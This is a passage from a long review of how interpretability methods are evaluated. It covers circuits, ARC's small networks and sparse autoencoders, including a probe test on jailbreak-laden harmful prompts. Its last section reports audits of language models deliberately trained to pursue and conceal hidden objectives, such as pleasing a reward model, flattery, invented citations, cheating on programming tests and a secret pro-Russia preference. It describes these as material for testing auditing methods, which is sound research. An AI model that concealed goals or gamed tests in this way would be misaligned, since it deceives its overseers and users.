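Gao illustrates progress by comparing the 2022 name circuit with his own circuits from 2025. The name circuit had more than two dozen heads, each with 64 channels (separate lines of information), and left the ordinary neurons unexplained. Gao's circuits explain what he considers roughly similar behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they survive a harsher ablation. But his team also built new models. Under the same harsher ablation, the circuits of dense models were still about 16 times larger, so researchers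 have made much less progress on ordinary models than the comparison with 2022 suggests. Gao concedes that building new models makes the comparison harder, and guesses that his team can extend the technique to existing ones, which would be much better evidence of progress.

The main objection in the comments on his essay came from the reader who thought full understanding was unattainable. This reader had also become less optimistic about even good approximate arguments because of "self-repair and negative heads", and Wang and colleagues had found examples of both. An explanation that omits the backup heads looks right until someone removes the name mover heads, and there may be other backup components that appear only under tests nobody has tried. This counts more against the goal of full understanding than against the series of tests, which can be useful even if nobody ever passes the last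 one.

A mathematician asked in another comment whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of the data but none for all of it. The quotation-mark circuit gives some reason to take this seriously, because only some of its parts had exactly the same meaning throughout the training text. So even if a circuit passes every test on one task, its labels may mislead someone who relies on them elsewhere.

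### Two credible explanations of one mechanism

Stricter tests also don't settle which explanation is right when two teams' explanations pass different tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed contradictory explanations for the same mechanism in a neural network. Both papers seemed credible and passed peer review. Wu and colleagues later found that each was partly right, and that the results could not be compared because the two papers had used different experimental methods.

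Choices of method can easily have this effect. Suppose that restoring one head raises the gap between a right and a wrong answer from 0 to 2, while restoring another raises it from 3 to 6 on a different prompt. The second head has the larger effect on the gap, but the first has the larger effect on the probability of the right answer, adding 38 percentage points where the second adds fewer than 5. Neither measure is wrong, but two teams that chose different measures would rank the heads in opposite orders.

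Lan and colleagues argue that someone deciding whether to use a model in medicine can't work with this kind of ambiguity. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results after a paper appears. The community would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines, as biologists did when they agreed on what every report of a certain gene experiment must contain. Auditors would also trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that certifies a paper, and want people to test the system before they trust it.

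One dispute isn't enough to tell how often peer review misses a conflict, and ordinary research did eventually resolve this one. The stronger argument for auditing is that it would record the test conditions before anyone needs them. Its weakness is that researchers may not contribute. Gao and Shlegeris both noticed that researchers have little reason to publish unimpressive results, and a platform for negative results would depend on the same people. It would probably have to give them credit they don't now get from journals.

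### A network with 432 weights

A reader of Gao's essay suggested that researchers fully explain one-layer models before moving on to two-layer models. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how hard even that would be. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC could not fully explain the next one it studied in depth, which has 432.

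ARC defines an explanation as a way to work out a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and receives two numbers. Its choice between them depends on a comparison of the two numbers, each scaled by its own multiplier. For most inputs the multipliers favour the right answer, and in the remaining cases they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. ARC calculated from this that the network should err about once in 2π × 2,048 (roughly 13,000) tries, which was very close to the measured error rate.

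ARC then checks whether the explanation is as simple as it should be by measuring, in bits, how much surprising information it takes from the weights. A fact that was equally likely to be true or false counts as 1 bit, and a match to 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11. The total for this network is about 40 bits, including 22 for two such matches. ARC thinks training plausibly had to fix about that many bits to make the network work, so it considers the explanation a full understanding rather than a long list of coincidences.

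The network with 432 parameters takes sequences of ten numbers and gets 95.3% of them right. ARC worked out what several of its 16 hidden neurons compute. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and others track the largest number with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build their own network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in theirs. Knowing a good way to do the task was not enough to explain how the trained network does it, and the errors in their approximate descriptions added up.

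ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation. That baseline is demanding, since testing 10,000 random sequences would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard success as a major breakthrough. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk at the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

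This definition of an explanation is stricter than the one most researchers use. Someone could know the role of every neuron and still be unable to calculate the network's accuracy with little computation. A very small network may also have to squeeze its work into fewer neurons than the task needs, and a large model might do it more tidily. ARC replies, in effect, that language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should expect to explain how it does them. That seems right for Gao's goal of full understanding, but the failure on the 432-parameter network matters much less to someone who only wants to know which heads move a name.

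### The six questions

1. The main controls were not null models. Wang and colleagues compared their heads with average heads in the same model, and Gao and colleagues compared sparse models with dense ones. Méloux and colleagues cite reports of plausible circuits in random networks, so an untrained copy would be a worthwhile addition.

2. The bracket circuit led to predictions about long lists and stray brackets that held. From the name circuit, Wang and colleagues predicted that mentioning Mary twice would confuse GPT-2 Small, and its error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They admit that people could have found these examples without the circuit.

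3. None of these studies planted a mechanism and asked others to find it. ARC's hand-built networks could serve as an answer key, because someone chose what each neuron should do.

4. Results under stricter tests are mixed. The name circuit failed the search for missing parts, and the simple account of induction heads did badly until researchers made it more complicated. Sparse circuits survive a harsher ablation, but they have yet to pass causal scrubbing, which Gao and colleagues say is necessary for full confidence.

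5. As tools, circuits have little to show. ARC roughly matched random testing on the network with 32 parameters and could not do so on the one with 432. The flaw that Gao and colleagues found in dense models is a small discovery of the right kind, though ordinary tests with long lists might also have found it.

6. Researchers explained several failures well, most clearly when they found the heads that took over from the name movers. The sparse models repair the size and untidiness of earlier circuits, but the claim now concerns a model built to be explained. Only better bridges to ordinary models would restore the original claim.

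## Sparse autoencoders: good scores on internal measures, poor results on tasks

Gao and colleagues got readable circuits by training a new kind of model, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Many researchers turned to this method in 2023, when single neurons seemed unreadable, hoping that each number would stand for one thing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on it. In March 2025 the team reported that the method had performed worse than a linear probe on a practical task, and said it would deprioritize the work.

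### Rebuilding activations from a few parts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy its input. The input x is the list of activations at one point in a language model. An encoder turns x into a list f(x), and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f(x) = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The autoencoder learns the weights W and the constants b. Researchers call each entry of f(x) a latent, and hope that it corresponds to a feature of the model. There are often 16 to 64 times as many latents as activations, so copying would be easy if the autoencoder could use them all at once. The training objective therefore charges for activity:

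loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using latents. Each latent has a direction, which is the list of numbers it adds to the rebuilt activations when the latent equals 1.

Suppose a model represents dogs, cars and boats with only two activations. The autoencoder has learned a latent for each, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Its encoder uses the same numbers as weights, and all the constants are zero. For a text about a dog, the activations are (2, 0.1). The dog latent is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0.1 = 2. The sums for the car and boat latents are −0.91 and −1.09, so both are set to zero. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which is wrong by 0.1 on the second activation. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.21. The first activation has no single meaning because cars and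 boats also affect it, but the latents (2, 0, 0) mean "dog" because only the dog latent is active.

Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent. Researchers interpret a latent much as they interpret a neuron, by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature and the dog feature in Neuronpedia's catalogue both came from sparse autoencoders.

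### What the internal measures leave out

Researchers usually report L0, the average number of latents active on a token, and how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. With 73,728 latents, an L0 of 160 means about 0.2% are active on an average token. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activations. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect.

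Loss recovered measures how much the reconstruction errors harm the model. Researchers replace the activations with the rebuilt ones and let the model continue from there:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with the activations set to zero, and is 2.5 with the rebuilt activations, the score is 95%, even though a rise in loss from 2 to 2.5 would make a language model noticeably worse. The score is so high because setting all the activations to zero does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison.

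Latents can also score better on these measures without matching anything the model uses. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "lawn" in the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two nearly always occur together. For the activations (1, 1), an autoencoder with one latent for each feature has a penalty of 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. A single latent for "dog on a lawn", with direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41, rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.14. The combined latent therefore scores better in training, even if the model uses the two features separately.

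Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that an autoencoder can explain much of the variance in activations without recovering the directions that make them up. They made 100-dimensional artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

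In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and TopK recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. This suggests that the method could miss a rare but dangerous feature. The experiment is artificial because it assumes that features occur independently, but it also assumes that the superposition hypothesis is true, so the conditions should have favored the method.

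Automatic descriptions have a different weakness, which is that their average score can mislead. As with neurons, one language model describes each latent, another tests the description, and researchers average the scores. In the Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe an extreme case. In their example, an autoencoder has 10,000 latents for a layer with 1,000 activations. Each of 9,000 latents detects one particular pair of words, and the other 1,000 copy the layer's activations in unreadable form. About 90% of the latents are easy to describe, but the unreadable ones account for nearly all of the reconstruction. The team therefore recommended giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

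### A test the method was expected to win

The Google DeepMind team chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot as a useful task on which sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless prompts in its training set. The team expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder latents to pick up mainly the relevant concepts, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

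The test used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts meant to get past a model's safeguards, such as an instruction to play a cocky genius. Some of the harmless prompts contained a harmful request, but the user only wanted to know how many words it had. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training prompts.

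The linear probe's chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one was 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could properly separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training set. Probes that used about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to beat the linear probe.

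The team had not trained its autoencoders on the model's own chat replies, which might have put the method at a disadvantage, so they trained them further on chat data. This closed about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the activations the autoencoders rebuilt, and found that the autoencoders were discarding information that a detector needed. On familiar test prompts the score fell by only about 0.002, but on unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with the retrained ones.

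We still can't tell from this whether the latents were wrong. Perhaps harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have done worse. The autoencoder may also have missed some of the concepts, or represented accidental patterns as clearly as relevant ones. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes and said they were no longer sure that a perfect autoencoder should do better. The experiment is strong evidence against using these autoencoders to detect harmful requests, but weaker evidence about how well they describe the model.

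### More tasks and better baselines

A single task could be a bad choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an athlete plays basketball. They made the tasks harder by providing few training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeling some training examples, or testing on a different kind of text from the training text.

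The researchers asked how much an engineer who already had five ordinary kinds of classifier would gain from adding sparse autoencoders. For each task, the engineer picked the method that did best on a validation set, and the researchers scored that choice on separate test data. This kept them from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the test. With plenty of clean data, the engineer chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. There was no average gain when examples were scarce or answers were unbalanced either, though the engineer chose autoencoders for up to 40 tasks. When the labels were noisy or the text changed, the engineer could not have relied on validation data, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary one and again found no advantage for the autoencoder.

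One failure occurred because a latent's description, though right about English, suggested a more general concept than the latent had learned. The researchers had a language model describe the latents, and it linked this one to mentions of living rooms. The latent predicted almost perfectly whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", with a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was less active on every translation than on the English phrase, and completely inactive on the French one.

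Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders on one biology dataset. Their probes combined information from every token in a prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. With last-token probes, the autoencoders beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoders use every token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a good way to use every token too, so much of the apparent advantage had come from giving the autoencoders more text than the baselines.

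In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they repeatedly believed promising results at first, only for the improvements to disappear once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had hoped the autoencoders would do better, which makes the negative result more convincing and suggests that favourable comparisons by other enthusiasts are worth rechecking.

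### Steering a model and removing knowledge

Researchers also use autoencoders to change a model's behaviour. For example, to make a model write about baseball, they fix a baseball latent at a high value, decode the result and let the model continue. They also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that the intervention changes only the chosen latent's contribution.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it is fluent, follows the user's instruction and includes the chosen concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Steering therefore fails if it is too weak to introduce the concept or so strong that the text becomes incoherent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much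 better than the other methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated the method. The benchmark used automatic labels from Neuronpedia and one steering strength for every latent. They instead matched latents to user-assigned tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a strength for each latent. In several subject areas, the steered answers scored about as well as those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute and was one of the benchmark's baselines. When they checked only whether the intended topic appeared, most of the gap between steering and prompting disappeared.

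The overall scores still fell short of prompting, so the subtitle's claim that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines" is true only of some baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions, but that doesn't matter to an engineer who needs text about baseball. The result does support part of the research claim. Many latents apparently have the effect that a good label describes, so bad labels and badly chosen latents explain some of the original failure. However, the new method needs labelled data, and autoencoders were supposed to be attractive partly because they didn't need any.

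Fixing latents at chosen values has also been a disappointing way to remove knowledge from a model. In a 2024 study that Kantamneni and colleagues cite, Farrell and colleagues tried this with latents related to biological weapons, and it was less effective than the baselines. However, another team beat its baselines when it used an autoencoder to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues accept that result but call such cases somewhat niche, because "is a regular expression" is an unusually simple concept for an autoencoder to capture.

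### Good scores from an untrained model

Latents that perform worse than a probe might still describe the model correctly, so researchers also need to check whether the scores depend on anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder, then tested how well the descriptions identified the tokens on which each latent was active.

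In many cases the trained and random models got similar scores, both for the descriptions and for reconstruction. In a control, each token received a new random input every time it appeared, so the model could not recognise repeated words. Descriptions of the control's latents did about as badly as guessing, which shows that the measure can detect a complete absence of structure. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a random model predicts text terribly with or without an autoencoder.

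Heap and colleagues suspect that the structure comes from language itself. Even a model with random weights responds consistently to the word "dog", which appears in only a small share of texts, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for it. The description "the word dog" would be correct and score very well, although the model has learned nothing about dogs.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens, which measures how widely that activity is spread. A latent active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on "dog", "puppy", "hound" and "leash" has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In random models, it generally stayed lower and did not show the same rise. High entropy doesn't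 prove abstraction, though, since a meaningless latent could also be active on many words. The researchers conclude that the usual scores are insufficient, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

Anthropic researchers had run a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023, and the trained model scored clearly better than the random one. Heap and colleagues found that the gap was larger in small models than in bigger ones. A method can therefore pass a null test when it is new and fail the same test later, when people use it on larger models.

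### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a different null model. They kept the trained language model and restricted what the autoencoder could learn, then compared the results with those of ordinary autoencoders. Their best-performing restricted version started with random directions and had to keep each one close to where it began, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The comparison on Gemma 2 2B looks bad for the ordinary autoencoders:

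| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

But a direction that stays "near random" can still move substantially toward a real feature. The activations in this experiment have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 to a real feature would be about 30 times what is typical by chance. The restricted autoencoders may therefore have learned a lot, which makes the near-ties weaker evidence than they seem.

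The versions with fully fixed random directions provide a cleaner test. Their explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and on changing facts they scored 0.57–0.62, against 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary version. On these measures, learning the directions helps considerably. But when detecting a concept from one latent, the fully random and ordinary versions both scored 0.70 at one level of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands a few will match almost any concept by chance. Chance matches among many comparisons also produced the false findings in the dead salmon study.

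They describe their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on the method, and their results support that reading. Clearly beating all the restricted versions would be better evidence for a new autoencoder than any existing score.

### Discovering concepts and detecting known ones

Training a probe to detect something, such as harmful requests, requires examples of it, so someone who doesn't yet know what to look for can't train one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says his Google DeepMind team found sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations. But when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, the autoencoders performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors (simple directions usually computed from the difference between two sets of activations).

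His team made a small discovery of this kind while working on detecting harmful requests. One latent was surprisingly good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The team fixed this and other accidental differences before training any of the probes, so the linear probe that beat the autoencoders was trained on data that the autoencoders had helped to clean. The team doubted that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had also read through the data.

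Kantamneni and colleagues had similar experiences, but then looked for easier ways to get the same results. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, they used one latent to discover that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. They later found the same clue by running a probe, an ordinary classifier, over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it responded most strongly. Another latent seemed not to match the labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. A probe also picked out suspicious sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled examples. A probe learns from wrong labels as well as right ones, while the autoencoder was trained without labels.

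In these cases the researchers had a labelled dataset and lacked only an explanation for its oddities. The stronger argument for autoencoders comes from discoveries for which no such dataset existed. Nanda's team found latents that indicate whether a model knows facts about the person or thing just mentioned. They did not search for latents that affect whether the model declines to answer, yet changing the ones they found affected whether it said that it didn't know. This makes the result more convincing than if they had searched for a direction with that effect. In other work, researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to discover signs that a model plans ahead. This close relative of the autoencoder learns to reproduce what a model's layers compute.

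Once someone has made such a discovery, a simpler method may be able to confirm it. A researcher can collect famous and invented names, train a probe to separate them, and test whether it works on new names. This doesn't make the autoencoder redundant, because nobody would have collected those names without the hypothesis. But a list of successful discoveries leaves out how many latents researchers read before they found a useful one, and how many of their guesses turned out to be wrong. A fair comparison would give one group an autoencoder and another group the same amount of time with neurons, search tools or the model's own answers, and count the discoveries that survive a check. Neurons are now a serious competitor for this purpose, since language models can label them and nobody has to train an autoencoder first. (The next section covers a test of this kind, in which teams looked for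 a model's hidden objective.)

### What Google DeepMind learned in 2024

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on sparse autoencoders and extend them to larger models. The team showed that the method did not break down on larger models, and developed designs that reconstructed activations more accurately at the same sparsity. Nanda later said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team could lower the reconstruction error but could not say how low it had to be, or what a researcher could do with the improvement.

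They learned more once they tried to use the method for tasks. Their prediction about unfamiliar prompts failed, but testing it showed them that linear probes were much better than they had expected. They also found out why some autoencoders develop latents that are active on a large share of all tokens and are often unreadable. The usual L0 penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so it is the same whether all latents are active occasionally or a few are active constantly. Adding a penalty for frequently active latents removed most of them and made reconstruction only slightly worse. This was an improvement, though it would have looked like a step backwards on the measure the team had been trying to improve.

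Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but did not think these alone justified changing course. They gave more weight to the combined failures in probing, steering and unlearning. They argued that if autoencoders were the breakthrough many had hoped for, it should have been easier to find a convincing task on which the method beat the baselines. They had justified the field's large investment by the chance that the method would transform the rest of interpretability. Once that looked unlikely, the investment looked too large, even though the method still had uses.

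They therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority without telling other researchers to stop. They kept the method for exploring puzzling behaviour and recommended studying its specific faults. One such fault is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general latent should cover. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, seemed to have reduced this fault substantially. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni's team, draws the same distinction as Laudan between pursuit and acceptance. It calls working on better autoencoders reasonable, as long as nobody confuses this with believing that the current ones are great.

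### Would task tests in early 2024 have been premature?

Waiting can be defended. An autoencoder trained in a few months may fail because it was trained poorly, and in one test, further work on chat data later closed about half the gap. Steering also looked worse in 2025 than after Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from one that someone will fix, and this would have been harder still in early 2024. A team that dropped the method after one bad result might have missed the latents for known and unknown names.

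Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using autoencoders of the same size on the same model. The newer designs did slightly better on probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. An early test on the same tasks would therefore probably have given much the same result as the 2025 test. It would also have been easy to run, because linear probes had been available since 2016 and the Google DeepMind test needed only a few thousand prompts.

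Early task tests could have guided the work, but it would have been premature to abandon the method because of them. The team would have learned from a poor result in early 2024 that better reconstruction was not producing better detectors, and they could have looked for the cause instead of lowering the error further. This might have saved them several months, but probably not a full year, because they also needed large autoencoders for the discoveries, and only further work could show that failures on several tasks were part of a pattern.

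### The six questions

1. The usual scores often fail on null models. Random networks get similar scores for descriptions and reconstruction, though the spread of activity over tokens does separate them from trained ones. Autoencoders with fully random directions do clearly worse on reconstruction and on changing facts, so training the directions does achieve something.

2. The boldest prediction, that probes on a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar prompts, failed. The latents for known and unknown names provide a smaller success, because changing them affected the model's answers in a way that the search had not selected for.

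3. Recovery of known answers depends heavily on the design and the data. On artificial activations, TopK found nearly every direction when all were equally common, and fewer than half when some were rare. The other three designs did badly in both cases.

4. Most advantages shrank when researchers improved the baselines, as the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% shows. Steering is an exception, because better labels and individually chosen strengths raised its scores a good deal.

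5. Autoencoders generally lose to linear probes at detection and to prompting at steering. Their best results are discoveries that nobody had thought to look for. Whether another exploratory method would have made the same discoveries in the same time remains an open question.

6. Researchers have explained some failures, such as the latent that recognised living rooms only in English, and repaired a few, such as the constantly active latents. But they have also lowered the claim. In 2023 many hoped that the latents would be the model's true features, while the current case for the method is mainly that it suggests hypotheses for other methods to test.

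## Tests with a known answer: planted trojans and hidden objectives

Researchers rarely have a known answer against which to check a hypothesis from a sparse autoencoder, but they can test a method on a system whose workings they already know or on a model with a planted flaw. In such tests, several methods have given wrong or uninformative answers. It is much less clear whether a method that finds planted flaws will also find natural ones.

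### The Donkey Kong transistor

The study of the 6502 chip that Furman cites is Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) accurate enough to start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

First they disabled each transistor in turn and checked which of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to only one or two games, so a researcher who trusted ablation might wrongly label one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each transistor helps with some simple step, such as adding two digits, and Donkey Kong happened to need that step to start. The ablation correctly showed that the game fails without the transistor, but naming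 the transistor after the game is like labeling a neuron "dog" when it detects drooping ears.

Correlation was also an unreliable guide to what a transistor did. Some transistors switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they examined had no direct role in setting brightness.

Other analyses found real structure. One compressed the activity of the whole chip into six signals, some of which followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Still, none of the analyses led to the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores and an arithmetic unit. The data covered only three games starting up, which may have been too little to reveal all this. Jonas and Kording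 thought that disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Because they already knew how the chip worked, they could tell the real findings from the misleading ones, which nobody can do with a brain. They proposed that neuroscientists test their methods on systems like this chip.

### Forks and cicadas

A chip resembles a neural network only loosely, so in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. To plant one, the researchers mislabeled a tiny share of the training images, all containing the trigger, and trained the network a little longer.

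Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted onto a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Another four changed the style of the whole image, for instance to look like wood grain. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that could make the network answer "cicada". The smiley face worked on 95.8% of images and the fork on only 30.8%.

An engineer can't find a trojan by testing the network on photographs unless some of them happen to contain the trigger. Saliency maps have the same limitation, because they explain the network's answer to a photograph the engineer already has. Casper and colleagues made the task easier for 16 saliency methods by testing them on images that contained the trigger, but most still struggled to mark it better than an edge detector did.

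Feature-synthesis methods don't need such images, because they construct a picture that produces a chosen response. The snout and drooping ear that excited neuron 3 would be an example. For the fork trojan, a method searches for pictures that the network labels "cicada", and if it works well, the pictures should look like forks. The researchers tried seven existing methods and two of their own. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

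No single method got people to 50% accuracy on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The group that saw all the pictures did best, although its lead was not statistically significant. Methods succeeded and failed on different trojans in ways that were hard to predict, so Casper and colleagues recommended building a toolbox of methods instead of looking for one best method. None of the methods generally worked on the style triggers. Pictures made for neurons inside the network helped people less than pictures made for the network's final answer.

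These scores overstate how well the methods work. If 43% of people recognise a trigger and the rest guess among the eight options, about half will choose correctly. An engineer looking for a real fault has no such list, and a vaguely metallic smear may be enough to pick "fork" from a list without being enough to suggest forks unprompted. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be much harder to find. But because they tested only 12 trojans with one survey design, they were also unsure how much a failure should count against a method.

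### From human teams to 56 models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was to please the system that scored the model's answers during training. Four teams that had not been told the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

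The successful teams' methods included inspecting sparse autoencoder features. But the audit also used techniques that don't require access to the model's internals, such as having the model write the user's next message, which may elicit information it withholds in its own replies. We therefore can't infer from three successes out of four how much interpretability added. Nobody can repeat the audit with the same people, either, because they now know the answer.

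Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each run with no memory of earlier ones. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. To plant each behaviour, they trained one copy on chats that showed it and another on invented documents that described it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from revealing the behaviour, which made 56 models in all. The agent could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

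| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Model finishes an answer begun for it | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well.

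Sheshadri and colleagues tested five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

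One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of governments. The agent did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two tools that only prompted the model.

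The agent caused some of the failures. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of test inputs, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence. That would not fix every tool, though. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent investigated problems that didn't exist.

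Plain text continuation reached 86.6% on models that were trained on documents about their own behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing. But a model trained on thousands of such documents will tend to write more of them, so this tool may be detecting traces of how the researchers planted the flaw, which would be absent if the flaw had arisen naturally.

### Models that explain themselves, truly or falsely

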